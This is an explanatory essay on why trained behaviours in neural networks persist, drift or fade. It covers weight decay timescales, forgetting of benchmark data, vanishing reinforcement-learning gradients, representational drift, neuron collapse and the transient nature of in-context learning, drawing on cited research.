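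Pre-training is long enough for weight decay to matter a great deal. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey et al., 2025) found that the AdamW timescale giving the lowest loss was about the length of the whole run at one token per parameter, and about 1% of the run at 1,000 tokens per parameter. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, with a learning rate that falls steadily to zero, a parameter that received no new gradient updates would halve about 70 times. A skill learned in the first days of training therefore lasts to the end only if later data keeps reinforcing it.

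The half-life also changes during a run. Under AdamW, the total shrinkage depends on the sum of the learning rates, so a fine-tune whose rate falls linearly to zero loses about half as much as one at a constant rate. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports better results when weight decay itself weakens during training. With such a schedule, values set late in training would last longer than those set early.

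### Forgetting runs faster than decay

Experiments on language models show that decay poorly predicts how long an unused memory lasts. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into a limited stretch of pre-training, then continued training without them. This is close to setting $w$ to zero, but only for the extra accuracy gained from seeing those exact questions.

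A model with 124 million parameters saw some of the questions 144 times. After training on roughly 12.5 billion more tokens of clean text, it did no better on them than on questions it had never seen. The researchers repeated this further training with four strengths of weight decay. The model forgot even with no weight decay, and stronger decay made it forget faster. At every strength, its advantage on the repeated questions disappeared before decay alone would have removed it.

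In the open model OLMo-7B, training on each question four times raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. Another 25,000 training steps removed 87% of that gain. The decay formula therefore gives a rough upper limit on how long an unrehearsed memory survives. On that basis, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. They tested only benchmark questions, and nobody has tested the estimate for Llama 3 405B experimentally.

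New data seems to cause most of the forgetting. When the 124-million-parameter model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of fresh text, forgetting levelled off before the advantage was gone. This may be because familiar text produces small gradients, which change the parameters less, though the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Spreading a question's repetitions evenly through training led to the least forgetting, less even than concentrating them near the end.

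Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, found related effects without removing anything from the data. They measured the loss of finished models on their own training batches, in the original order, producing 600 curves from models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The AdamW timescale was the main influence on which batches had the lowest loss. But early batches were retained less well than the moving average predicted, and the researchers attribute this to drift. An update that suited the network when it was made may no longer suit it after the other parameters have moved. In one run the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps, and the finished model had lower loss on batches from before the drop than on the last batches in training.

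The models in these studies forgot particular pieces of text. Their general ability to answer questions or predict words didn't decay, because every new batch exercised it.

### The pull returns when performance slips

In the toy model, the pull grows again as soon as the margin starts to fall. Near the balance point for the heaviest behaviour, losing one unit of margin multiplies the pull by about 2.7. At a margin of zero the pull reaches $w/2$, so the hundredfold difference in weight again produces a hundredfold difference in pull, as the last column of the table shows.

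To see what this means under pressure, suppose that training on other material pushes the margin down with a constant force $f$. The balance becomes

$$\frac{w}{1+e^\theta} = \lambda\theta + f$$

A push of 0.1 moves the three margins from 1.63, 3.36 and 5.25 to about −1.63, 2.0 and 4.2. The network now usually gets the lightest behaviour wrong, but it still gets the heaviest right with about 99% probability. In general the answer flips once the push $f$ exceeds half the weight $w$, so a behaviour with a hundred times the weight withstands a push a hundred times as strong.

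This partly reconciles Shah's point about vanishing gradients with Pope's about repair, because the repair starts once there is some damage. A heavily trained behaviour should therefore change a little under other training and then stop changing.

As ungrokking showed, none of this protects behaviour on inputs outside the training data. The research group Geodesic illustrates the same limit with a small simulation of reinforcement learning. Its agent mixes three patterns of reasoning, one of which usually fails. The other two do equally well on the training tasks, but only one of them also succeeds on other tasks. Runs that started with different mixtures of these two had indistinguishable training curves, but only the run that began with more of the reliable pattern did well outside the training tasks. The reward had maintained good performance in training without favouring either pattern.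 Geodesic presents the simulation as an aid to intuition and doesn't claim that language models behave like this.

The one-parameter model has a single mechanism, so nothing can replace it, and $\theta$ can grow or shrink but can't become simpler or narrower. In a real network, a second mechanism might handle the same training examples and keep the loss low, and the first could then fade without the loss pulling it back. The model also gives the behaviour its own parameter, although real behaviours share parameters, and it doesn't specify what produces the push $f$.

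### When every attempt earns the same reward

In reinforcement learning, the pull fades for a second reason. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, use the model's own attempts to estimate how a small change to the model would affect the average reward. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the covariance is zero, as in the boat example when the boat always wins, and the attempts give no information about which to prefer.

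A widely used method called GRPO makes the point exactly. For each question the model writes a group of answers, a program scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If seven answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 0.38 and the wrong one has about −2.65. If all eight are right, the formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the group's rewards have no effect on the model. The same happens when all eight are wrong.

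*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that the expected gradient for an input is close to zero whenever the rewards for it vary little, whether the average reward is high or low. This also holds for PPO, an older method that doesn't compare answers in groups. Optimisers like Adam don't solve the problem, because they rescale the total gradient and these inputs still contribute the same tiny share of it.

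If the model succeeds with probability $q$, the gradient with respect to its margin has magnitude $1-q$ under cross-entropy loss and $q(1-q)$ under the simplest form of policy-gradient reinforcement learning.

| Success rate | Supervised pull | Reinforcement pull | Chance that eight attempts include both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 57% |
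| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.8% |

Supervised training and reinforcement learning hold a behaviour that still works with nearly the same strength. As the behaviour fails, the supervised pull keeps growing because the training data contain the right answer whatever the model does. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) shows that cross-entropy is equivalent to a policy gradient in which the right token gets a reward of one over its probability and wrong tokens get nothing. A right token with a probability of one in a thousand would therefore get a reward of 1,000, which exactly offsets its rarity. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't scale the reward this way. Its pull against a gradual decline still grows until the success rate falls to about half, but if other training eliminates the behaviour completely, the reward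 can't restore it until the model happens to succeed again.

The loss of signal gets worse over a training run, according to *COPO* (2025), because the model masters the easy questions and keeps failing the hardest ones. Some developers use DAPO, a method that filters out questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. A mastered question then drops out of training until the model starts making mistakes on it.

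If nobody filters the questions, a KL penalty may still affect the model. Many developers add this penalty to discourage the model from moving away from a reference copy, often the model before reinforcement learning. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all the rewards in a group are equal, the penalty is the only part of the GRPO objective that still has a gradient. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) checked this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. In further training, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates.

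The penalty helps to keep a behaviour that the reference copy already had. If the model learned the behaviour during reinforcement learning, the penalty pulls it towards a model that lacked the behaviour, and the reward doesn't counteract this pull as long as every attempt succeeds. The pull is also weak, because its gradient on each token contains the same factor of $1-p$. Once the model begins to fail occasionally, some groups again contain both successes and failures, and the reward counteracts the penalty.

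## Internal change in a network whose performance stays the same

The loss corrects a behaviour when its outputs start to go wrong, but it doesn't correct internal changes that leave the outputs the same. Neuroscientists have recorded changes of this kind in animals. Many neurons respond to something specific in the outside world, such as a place cell, which fires when the animal is in one particular spot. In several brain regions, the responses of individual neurons shift gradually even though the surroundings stay the same and the animal learned them long ago. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

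Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, cite reports of drift going back to a 2013 study that followed place cells in CA1, part of the hippocampus. Later reports came from the parietal, visual and olfactory cortex. But one group found a stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats, and another attributes some of the apparent drift to variation in the animals' behaviour.

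Drift might simply result from the turnover of connections between neurons, or it might serve a purpose, such as marking when memories formed. But in CA1, responses change more when mice spend longer actively exploring a place, which suggests that the brain is still learning. Ratzon and colleagues therefore treat drift as a result of learning that continues after performance is already good, as also happens in a network late in training.

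### Drift with and without a direction

Noise in learning can move a network among the many parameter settings that solve its task equally well. If this movement is undirected, individual units change what they respond to, but overall properties, such as the share of units that are active, stay about the same. If the movement has a direction, some property steadily rises or falls while performance stays the same.

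An earlier modelling study found undirected drift in networks that learned by a biologically inspired rule with added noise. Only drift with a direction would support the view that heavily trained behaviour can erode into a simpler function.

### A network on a simulated track

Ratzon and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict what an agent moving along a corridor with patterned walls would see next, given the agent's velocity and current view. They added random noise to every parameter update and kept training long after the loss had levelled off.

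The loss fell quickly and stayed low. Meanwhile, the hidden units slowly changed which positions they responded to, as neurons do in recordings from animals. Fewer and fewer units responded at all, and those still active carried more information about the agent's position. In the runs that compared types of noise, the loss converged within 100,000 steps, and the researchers followed the networks for ten million.

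The researchers repeated the experiment in 1,151 simulations with other tasks, activation functions and learning rules. Nearly all showed fast learning followed by slow, directed change. The slow phase varied in speed by orders of magnitude depending on the strength of the noise. With plain gradient descent and no noise, nothing changed after the loss had converged. Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, made activity sparser even without added noise. The researchers suggest that its rescaling of the gradient acts like noise when the loss is near zero.

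They describe three overlapping phases:

| Phase | Loss | Share of active units | Responses of individual units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | Falls fast | Not yet settled | Take shape |
| Directed drift | Steady | Falls slowly | Change and become more specific |
| Undirected drift | Steady | Steady | Keep changing |

Rerunning the published code from the earlier modelling study revealed a long period of sparsening there too. That study had focused on the stage that followed, so the two studies may have observed different parts of the same process.

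Ratzon and colleagues then looked for the second phase in CA1 recordings from four laboratories. Three of the experiments began in an environment new to the animals, and the fourth began after only brief exposure. The recordings spanned between 200 minutes and 11 days. In all four, fewer cells took part over time, while the average cell became more informative about position. For one dataset, the researchers could count only active cells, because the published data didn't let them identify place cells.

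The match is encouraging, but the researchers chose experiments in which they believed the animals were still fairly new to the place. They also describe a fifth dataset with steady activity statistics, and they suspect that most drift experiments start too late to record the directed phase. That is plausible, but then a dataset without sparsening doesn't count against the theory unless there is independent evidence of how far the animal's learning had progressed. The comparison also rests on neural activity alone, because a mouse's training loss can't be measured. The assessment that *eLife* published with the paper describes the theoretical account as important and the evidence for it as convincing.

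### Why noise favours flatter solutions

If two solutions have exactly the same loss, it isn't obvious why noise should favour either. The reason is that noise keeps knocking the network slightly off its solution, and the loss nearby is not the same for both. Ratzon and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter loss that is zero along a line. A simple function of that sort is

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac{1}{2}x^2y^2$$

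Every point with $y=0$ is a perfect solution. The line of solutions is the floor of a valley whose walls have curvature $x^2$, so the valley gets flatter as $x$ approaches zero.

Suppose noise moves the network off the floor, to $y=\delta$. The slope of the loss is then $x^2\delta$ in the $y$ direction and $x\delta^2$ in the $x$ direction. At $x=2$ and $\delta=0.1$ these are 0.4 and 0.02. Gradient descent mostly moves the network back to the floor, but it also lowers $x$ a little. If the next disturbance goes the other way, to $\delta=-0.1$, the slope in $y$ changes sign while the slope in $x$ stays the same. Over many steps the movements in $y$ cancel, and the small reductions in $x$ add up.

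How fast this goes depends on how far the noise can push the network up the walls. If each step adds noise of variance $s^2$ to $y$, the noise and the restoring pull balance when the average of $\delta^2$ is about $s^2/(2\eta x^2)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The average change in $x$ per step is therefore

$$-\eta x\cdot\frac{s^2}{2\eta x^2}=-\frac{s^2}{2x}$$

The drift speeds up as the valley flattens. This agrees with measurements by Ratzon and colleagues, who found that small curvatures in their networks shrank towards zero while large ones hardly changed. If $x$ also receives noise, it wanders at random as it drifts, so it may not move steadily in a single run.

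With many parameters, the Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature in every direction. Near a perfect solution, the gradient after a disturbance $\delta$ is approximately

$$\nabla L(\theta+\delta)\approx H\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\left(\delta^{\top}H\delta\right)$$

where the second gradient treats $\delta$ as fixed. The first term averages to zero. The second does not, and following it downhill reduces a measure of curvature. The effect resembles a second, much weaker loss that acts only among solutions the main loss can't tell apart. Which measure of curvature falls depends on the noise. With noise in the parameter updates it is the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero curvatures, and with noise in the training labels it is their plain sum.

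Flatness and sparse activity go together in the track network because its activation function outputs zero whenever a unit's input is below a threshold. If a unit stays below the threshold on every input to the network, small changes to its parameters don't affect the output, so the loss is flat in all those directions. Ratzon and colleagues caution that other architectures and other kinds of noise will probably leave different signs in the activity.

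In ordinary training, the noise comes instead from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the estimate varies from batch to batch. If a network's loss is zero on every example, every example's gradient is zero too, and this noise disappears. A language model's loss never reaches zero in pre-training, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so the noise persists. Ratzon and colleagues' experiments don't show how much it would change such a model.

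### Collapse onto simpler subnetworks

Batch noise can also remove working parts from a network. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Stochastic Collapse* that if two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing parameters, this symmetry gives them the same gradient on every training example, so SGD can never separate them. Similarly, with most common activation functions, a neuron whose parameters are all zero receives no gradient and stays at zero. In either case, a smaller network could compute the same function. The researchers call such a region of parameter space an invariant set because SGD cannot leave it.

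They also show that noise can draw a network's neurons together. As two neurons become more alike, their gradients do too, so the noise that separates them weakens in proportion to the distance between them. Suppose that each step multiplies this distance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average distance over many runs doesn't change. But one step of each kind leaves 75% of the original distance, and ten of each leave about 6%. The neurons therefore end up close together in a typical run, while a few runs with very large distances keep the average up.

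More exactly, let the loss push the distance to grow at rate $\mu$, and let the noise have strength $\zeta$. The logarithm of the distance then changes at an average rate of

$$\mu-\frac{\zeta^2}{2}$$

If this is negative, the neurons merge. They can merge even when $\mu$ is positive, in which case the noise simplifies the network although keeping the neurons apart would lower the training loss. In this theory, $\zeta^2$ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

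Chen and colleagues worked out which patterns collapse first in a simplified linear network that learns several independent patterns from its data. A pattern collapses if its strength $s$ is below a threshold proportional to the learning rate and the noise. Removing a learned pattern from this network raises the squared error in proportion to $s^2$, so noise should eliminate the patterns that matter least to performance and leave the more important ones in place. Lowering the learning rate lowers the threshold, which allows some collapsed patterns to grow back, but slowly, because they start from almost nothing.

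To test the idea in larger networks, the researchers trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Training loss and test accuracy levelled off after about 10,000 steps. They kept the learning rate at 0.1 for varying periods beyond that point before cutting it to 0.01. The longer they waited, the fewer independent neurons the network had, and the higher its test accuracy after the cut. The layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly the same incoming and outgoing parameters.

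A network can keep getting simpler after its performance appears to have levelled off, and in this case the simpler network did better on new images. The experiment doesn't show that the merging caused the better accuracy, since training longer at a high learning rate changes other things as well. The theory's formula implies that smaller batches should produce more collapse, but changing the batch size affected the number of independent neurons in complicated ways.

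*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) describes how whole groups of units in a deep network can merge at once, because the network contains similar parts nested inside larger similar parts. Such a merger produces a spike in variation across repeated runs, because the units have merged in some runs but not in others. The paper reports sequences of these spikes in small image and tabular networks and in a transformer that does modular arithmetic, though the strength of the statistical support varied. Merged units can also separate again if the noise pushes them far enough apart.

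According to their analysis, noise that is equally strong in every direction separating two units can hold them together on its own only if there is just one such direction. Real neurons have many parameters and can differ in many directions, so either the noise must be uneven or something else, such as the loss or weight decay, must help. Ramachandran and Sra report that weight decay drives mergers under AdamW, so some effects that appear to come from noise in large models may come from weight decay.

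*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on whether SGD noise has a lasting effect on what a network learns. In deep linear networks, SGD noise can't increase the rank of a low-rank weight matrix (the number of independent patterns the matrix can pass on), though more uniform noise sometimes can. This makes simplification under SGD more or less one-way. But the paper also cites experiments in which image networks and transformers that switched from high noise to low noise reached the same solution as networks that had low noise throughout. If that is typical, noise has little lasting effect, contrary to what Chen and colleagues found in their image classifiers.

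### When a simplified network can no longer learn

A network that has lost independent parts may still do its current task well but learn the next one poorly. Researchers use the term "loss of plasticity" when a network that has been trained for a long time learns new material less well than a fresh network of the same design. This differs from forgetting because performance on the old tasks may be unharmed.

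In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026) argue that simplification causes networks to lose their ability to learn new tasks. They identify two traps, frozen units and duplicated units. A frozen unit's activation function has become flat for every input it encounters, so no gradient reaches its incoming parameters. Duplicated units produce the same outputs and receive the same error signals, so they remain duplicates as training continues. Their parameters don't have to be identical, as long as certain sums of them match. The duplicate trap depends on the network's structure and holds for any data, so training on a new task doesn't separate the units.

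To show this, the researchers trained a small network and then built one twice as wide from copies of its units. When they trained the wide network further with SGD or Adam, it could still represent only what the narrow one could. It began to escape this limit after a single step of added noise a hundredth the size of the gradient, or with dropout, which switches off random units during training. A vision transformer also escaped after a small disturbance, but did not move far.

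Noise can draw networks into these traps or free them, depending on whether it affects duplicated units identically. Batch noise does, so it creates no difference between them. Dropout and noise added separately to each parameter affect each unit differently, which breaks the symmetry.

Joudaki and colleagues also trained four kinds of network on a sequence of 40 image-classification tasks. Where accuracy on new tasks fell, the share of frozen or duplicated units rose, though this doesn't prove that one causes the other. A second experiment, which comes closer to an intervention, used a task whose rule kept changing. Under ordinary SGD, the network's internal activity gradually became less varied and its errors grew. Halfway through five million examples, the researchers switched to a training method that keeps injecting randomness, and both trends reversed. They leave open whether a network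 that has escaped this state can learn as freely as a new one.

They see a conflict between learning a fixed task and staying adaptable. Compressing many features into a few helps a network generalise on data that don't change, but also brings it closer to the traps. Internal simplification of a heavily trained behaviour could therefore do no harm until a developer wanted to broaden the behaviour or restore a lost part of it. The network might then have too few independent units left to do so easily.

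However, a network that is simple at the end of training may have become simple early. In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) explains how gradient descent can reduce a network's effective capacity near the start of training. In a network with one hidden layer, many neurons begin to turn towards the same few useful directions before the loss falls. Those that point the right way sooner grow exponentially faster. They then solve the task, which shrinks the error and leaves little gradient for the slower neurons to grow.

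Pinson trained 250 neurons on 200 small images, starting from very small parameters. After training, she could merge them into 150 with only 0.1% more loss. When she started from parameters of a more usual size, she could no longer merge neurons without affecting the loss, whether she used 200 or 2,000 images. So the number of redundant neurons depends heavily on how training begins, and a single count at the end can't distinguish early selection from later collapse. Telling them apart requires repeated measurements during training, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

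### Language-model circuits over 300 billion tokens

Small networks trained repeatedly on the same data differ greatly from language models, which mostly see new text. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits through 300 billion tokens of pre-training in Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved checkpoints each. The models they studied had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

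The researchers used four simple tasks. In one, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The other three were choosing a pronoun that fits a name, matching a verb to its subject, and giving a plausible end year for a war. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of components that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance on a task.

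Models generally stayed good at a task once they had learned it, but the components performing it changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one attention head began copying the correct name into the answer after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, the main one for finding the next item in a sequence (such as Friday after Thursday), lost this function towards the end of training, at the same time as a head in a later layer gained it. The researchers suggest that networks may have some way of compensating when a component changes, but they did not test how it works.

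The researchers also checked whether the algorithm for the task with the two names had changed. In that algorithm, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name into the answer. For each step, the researchers disrupted the heads responsible and measured the effect on the answer, as a share of the effect of disrupting everything that could feed into the step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. In models with between 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the shares stayed steady from the time the circuit formed until the end of training, even as individual heads joined and left the circuit.

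This counts against the idea that a heavily used behaviour must keep turning into something simpler. Some circuits stayed the same size and others fluctuated, with no consistent trend. However, the combined strength of the heads that find the next item eventually declined while performance on the year task held up, which resembles the sparsening on the simulated track. Tigges and colleagues note that the decline could happen if fewer heads did the job and each had more influence, but they did not establish that as the reason.

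The evidence for a stable algorithm comes from one task in one family of models, and the researchers warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. Their method can also miss details, because a circuit that reproduces 80% of the performance can leave out a secondary mechanism, and the number of components only roughly indicates the complexity of what they compute. Larger models tended to have more stable circuits, but the circuit for choosing pronouns changed substantially even late in training.

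### Equal on the training data, different elsewhere

Drift is easy to reconcile with a stable algorithm, because many combinations of heads can carry out the same three steps and the loss does not depend on which combination does so. It is much harder to infer from drift how the behaviour will hold up on unfamiliar inputs. Ratzon and colleagues measured the loss on the track where their network had trained, and Tigges and colleagues tested the two-name task on 70 sentences from a template. Neither test would show whether the behaviour had come to work on fewer inputs outside those conditions.

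Movement towards flatter solutions doesn't settle the matter either. Flatness means that small changes to the parameters have little effect on the outputs for the training data, but it doesn't directly limit how the outputs change when the inputs do. Ratzon and colleagues speculate that flatness and robustness to input changes are linked, and that a brain further along in its drift would be less likely to reorganise its place cells after a given change in its surroundings. They also point out that new inputs could distinguish two networks that otherwise look identical.

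In experiments on image networks, accuracy on new images has both improved and worsened as the networks kept changing internally. Chen and colleagues continued training at a high learning rate after performance had levelled off, and their networks ended up with fewer independent neurons and better accuracy on new images. Prakash and Martin's digit network got much worse on new images as it kept changing.

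## In-context learning that appears and then fades

A transformer can lose a strategy that fully solves its training task, even though the training data stay the same and the loss keeps falling. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, documented this for in-context learning. They used a task that networks could solve using either examples in the input or facts stored in the parameters, and tested for each strategy separately throughout training.

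### A task with two solutions

The task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. The researchers gave each of 1,600 characters a numerical label that never changed during training. A training sequence consists of eight drawings with their labels, then a ninth drawing whose label the network has to give. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth. Another three show one other character, so the network can't succeed just by repeating the most common label.

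Suppose the character K always has the label 23 and the character M always has 24. A training sequence might contain three drawings of K marked 23, three of M marked 24, two other characters, and then a new drawing of K. The network can find the earlier drawings of K and copy their label, which is in-context learning. Or it can ignore them and recall from its parameters that K is 23, which is in-weights learning. Both methods give the right answer, so we can't tell from training accuracy which one the network uses.

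The test for in-context learning changes the labels. One test sequence might show four drawings of K labelled 0 and four of M labelled 1, followed by another K for the network to label. The right answer is 0, and knowing K's original label, 23, doesn't help. In the next sequence K may be 1. The researchers compare only the network's scores for 0 and 1, so guessing is right half the time. The test for in-weights learning keeps the original labels but leaves K out of the first eight drawings, so the network has to know that K is 23. Guessing is right once in 1,600 tries.

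### Fifty million steps

Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 training steps, while in-context learning was still improving. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million. Their default network had 12 layers and represented each item in the sequence with 64 numbers. Its accuracy on the changed labels rose to a peak and then gradually fell. Meanwhile, it answered the training sequences with 100% accuracy, its training loss kept falling, and its score on the in-weights test slowly rose.

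In earlier work, in-context learning had faded when some training sequences contained no example of the character in question. That is easy to explain, because in-context learning can't solve those sequences. Here, however, every training sequence contained three matching examples. The drawings can form more than $10^{27}$ sequences, so the network was not seeing the same sequences repeatedly, but it was seeing the same 32,000 drawings. At 32 sequences per step, each drawing came up about 450,000 times on average in 50 million steps, so the network had plenty of opportunity to memorise its label.

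The network still named familiar characters correctly wherever the training data tested it, but it lost the ability to follow a new label that applied only within the current sequence. This is narrowing rather than forgetting, because no training sequence ever changed a label. The training loss depended only on naming familiar characters, and the network kept that ability. It had been able to follow changed labels only because of the strategy it was using at the time, and that ability disappeared with the strategy.

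### What slows the fading

The researchers varied the network and the data to see what would make in-context learning last.

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend; lower with 18 layers than with 12 | About as fast |
| More numbers per item (a wider network) | Higher | Slower |
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings of each character, from 10 to 20 | Higher | Faster |
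| Some characters moderately more common than others | Much later | Slower |
| A few characters far more common than the rest | Never appears | None to measure |

Adding more characters to the training data helped in-context learning, but adding many more drawings of the same characters did not. With the total fixed at 256,000 drawings, in-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly with 12,800 characters than with 1,600. Singh and colleagues suggest this may be because each character then appears less often. That fits the definition of weight as frequency times stake. A memorised label helps with only one character, so its weight falls as the number of characters grows, while in-context learning helps with all of them.

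L2 regularisation had the strongest effect. It adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, so training favours small parameters. As the researchers strengthened it, in-context learning declined more slowly, until it no longer faded within the training time they tested. Instead, in-weights learning appeared and then faded. Above a strength of 0.0001, in-context learning faded again and in-weights learning never developed, which suggests the penalty was interfering with learning in general.

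Even at the strengths that worked, preserving in-context learning meant losing almost all in-weights learning, and the network's training loss levelled off at a higher value. The researchers conclude that in-context learning needs smaller parameters than in-weights learning. If "simpler" means smaller parameters, then the fading narrows the network's behaviour without simplifying it, and the researchers describe the fading as in a sense the opposite of grokking.

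Weight decay reduced the fading when applied to the image encoder or to the MLP layers, but applying it to the attention layers alone didn't stop the fading. MLP layers process each position in the sequence separately, and other research has linked them to stored facts. Singh and colleagues take these results as evidence that in-context learning fades because it competes with memorised labels for space in the network. The results for wider networks fit this explanation. When the training data allowed only in-context learning, extra width didn't consistently improve it, so width probably slows the fading by easing the competition.

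In-context learning also faded when the researchers replaced the drawings with the numerical codes that LLaMA, a family of language models, uses for words and parts of words. It faded in every run where it appeared, and sooner than with the drawings.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, reproduced the rise and decline on Omniglot. Two of their networks retained more in-context learning than an ordinary twelve-layer network, but learned fewer labels in their weights. One ran the same four layers three times, and the other started with four layers and grew to twelve by copying some of them.

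### The strategy that takes over

The 2023 tests left some doubt about what replaced in-context learning, because scores on the in-weights test rose only slowly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading in a network small enough to analyse part by part, with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each sequence contained two labelled drawings of characters and a third for the network to label. There were 12,800 characters, most of them made by rotating or flipping the originals.

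The researchers used four tests. In the examples below, the network has learned in training that K is 23, M is 24, P is 31 and R is 32, and the question is always about K.

| Sequence | Labelled drawings | Answer from the matching example | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | K 23, M 24 | 23 | 23 |
| New labels | K 0, M 1 | 0 | Neither 0 nor 1 |
| Swapped labels | K 24, M 23 | 24 | 23 |
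| Right label, wrong character | P 23, R 32 | No match | 23 |
| Neither label nor character | P 31, R 32 | No match | 23 |

After in-context learning had faded, the network chose the correct label 98.7% of the time when it was one of the two in the input. When the correct label was absent, the network named the character correctly in only 0.08% of cases, against about 0.008% for guessing. A network that had memorised the labels would do well on both tests. The final strategy is therefore a hybrid, which the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning. The network uses memory to decide which label belongs to the character, but can give that label only if it appears in the input.

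The swapped labels show when the hybrid took over. At the peak of in-context learning, the network mostly gave the label next to the matching drawing. By the end, it always gave the label from training. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million sequences, it used both strategies, shifting steadily towards the hybrid. The network therefore still used some of its input, but stopped taking account of which drawing each label was next to.

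In-context learning in this network takes two steps. First, attention heads in layer 1 copy information about each drawing into the label that follows it. Induction heads in layer 2 then find the label whose copied information matches the drawing to be labelled, and copy that label to the output. In the hybrid, the layer 2 heads still find a matching label and copy it, but the layer 1 heads attend to the label itself instead of the drawing before it. The researchers believe that each label then carries memorised information about the character it usually goes with, although they couldn't confirm this directly.

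To locate the change, the researchers combined layers from different stages of training. When they took layer 2 from the end of training and layer 1 from successive earlier checkpoints, the combined network still showed the full rise and fall of in-context learning. When they instead fixed the embedding and layer 1 at a given checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing from that point on. So the switch happened in layer 1, and layer 2, which was half of the old mechanism, still worked. Putting back an earlier layer 1 restores in-context learning, so the fading looks more like masking than complete loss, though restoring the ability this way requires a saved copy of that layer.

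### How the later strategy helps the earlier one

Singh and colleagues found that the developing hybrid helps to produce in-context learning, which helps explain why in-context learning appears at all if training eventually favours the hybrid. They trained a network on sequences whose labels changed every time, so that only in-context learning could work, and learning stalled for a long time. In-context learning developed quickly when they instead used layer 2 from a network that had already settled into the hybrid and kept that layer fixed.

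This layer 2 might have been useful only because its network had itself used in-context learning earlier. To rule this out, the researchers trained a network on sequences that only the hybrid could solve. Its layer 2 also allowed a new network to learn in-context learning, but only if they took it after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. Beyond that, it was probably too specialised. When they trained networks with a fully developed hybrid on the original data, in-context learning never appeared.

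The two strategies therefore share layer 2 but need layer 1 to do different things. The researchers call this coopetition, a business term for rivals that also cooperate. They also ruled out two other explanations. Preventing layer 1 from attending to the previous item blocked in-context learning, but the hybrid still developed at about its usual pace, so the network does not have to go through in-context learning first. When they disabled the three layer 1 heads that in-context learning had used, from the start of training, it appeared only slightly later, so it did not depend on a lucky starting point.

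They also built a small mathematical model of the two strategies. Four lists of numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, stand for parts of the network, and starred letters for their ideal values. In-context learning uses $a$, $b$ and $c$, while the hybrid uses $d$, $b$ and $c$. Their errors are

$$E_1=\|a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2,\qquad E_2=\|d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2$$

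The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the next, so a strategy works only if all three of its parts are right. The loss is

$$L=(E_1+\mu)\,E_2+\alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

Because the errors multiply, improving either strategy lowers the loss. The last term penalizes keeping both $a$ and $d$. The constant $\mu$ puts in-context learning at a slight disadvantage, because a loss of $\mu E_2$ remains even when $E_1$ is zero.

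In the simulations, $d$ is eight times as long as $a$ and takes longer to learn, so in-context learning develops first. The loss then pulls on $d$ only weakly, in proportion to $\mu = 0.1$, but enough for the hybrid to keep improving. As it improves, $E_2$ approaches zero, and so does the pull that kept $a$ in place, which is proportional to $E_2$. The last term then shrinks $a$ to zero. The loss can therefore stop maintaining a mechanism that works perfectly because another has become slightly better.

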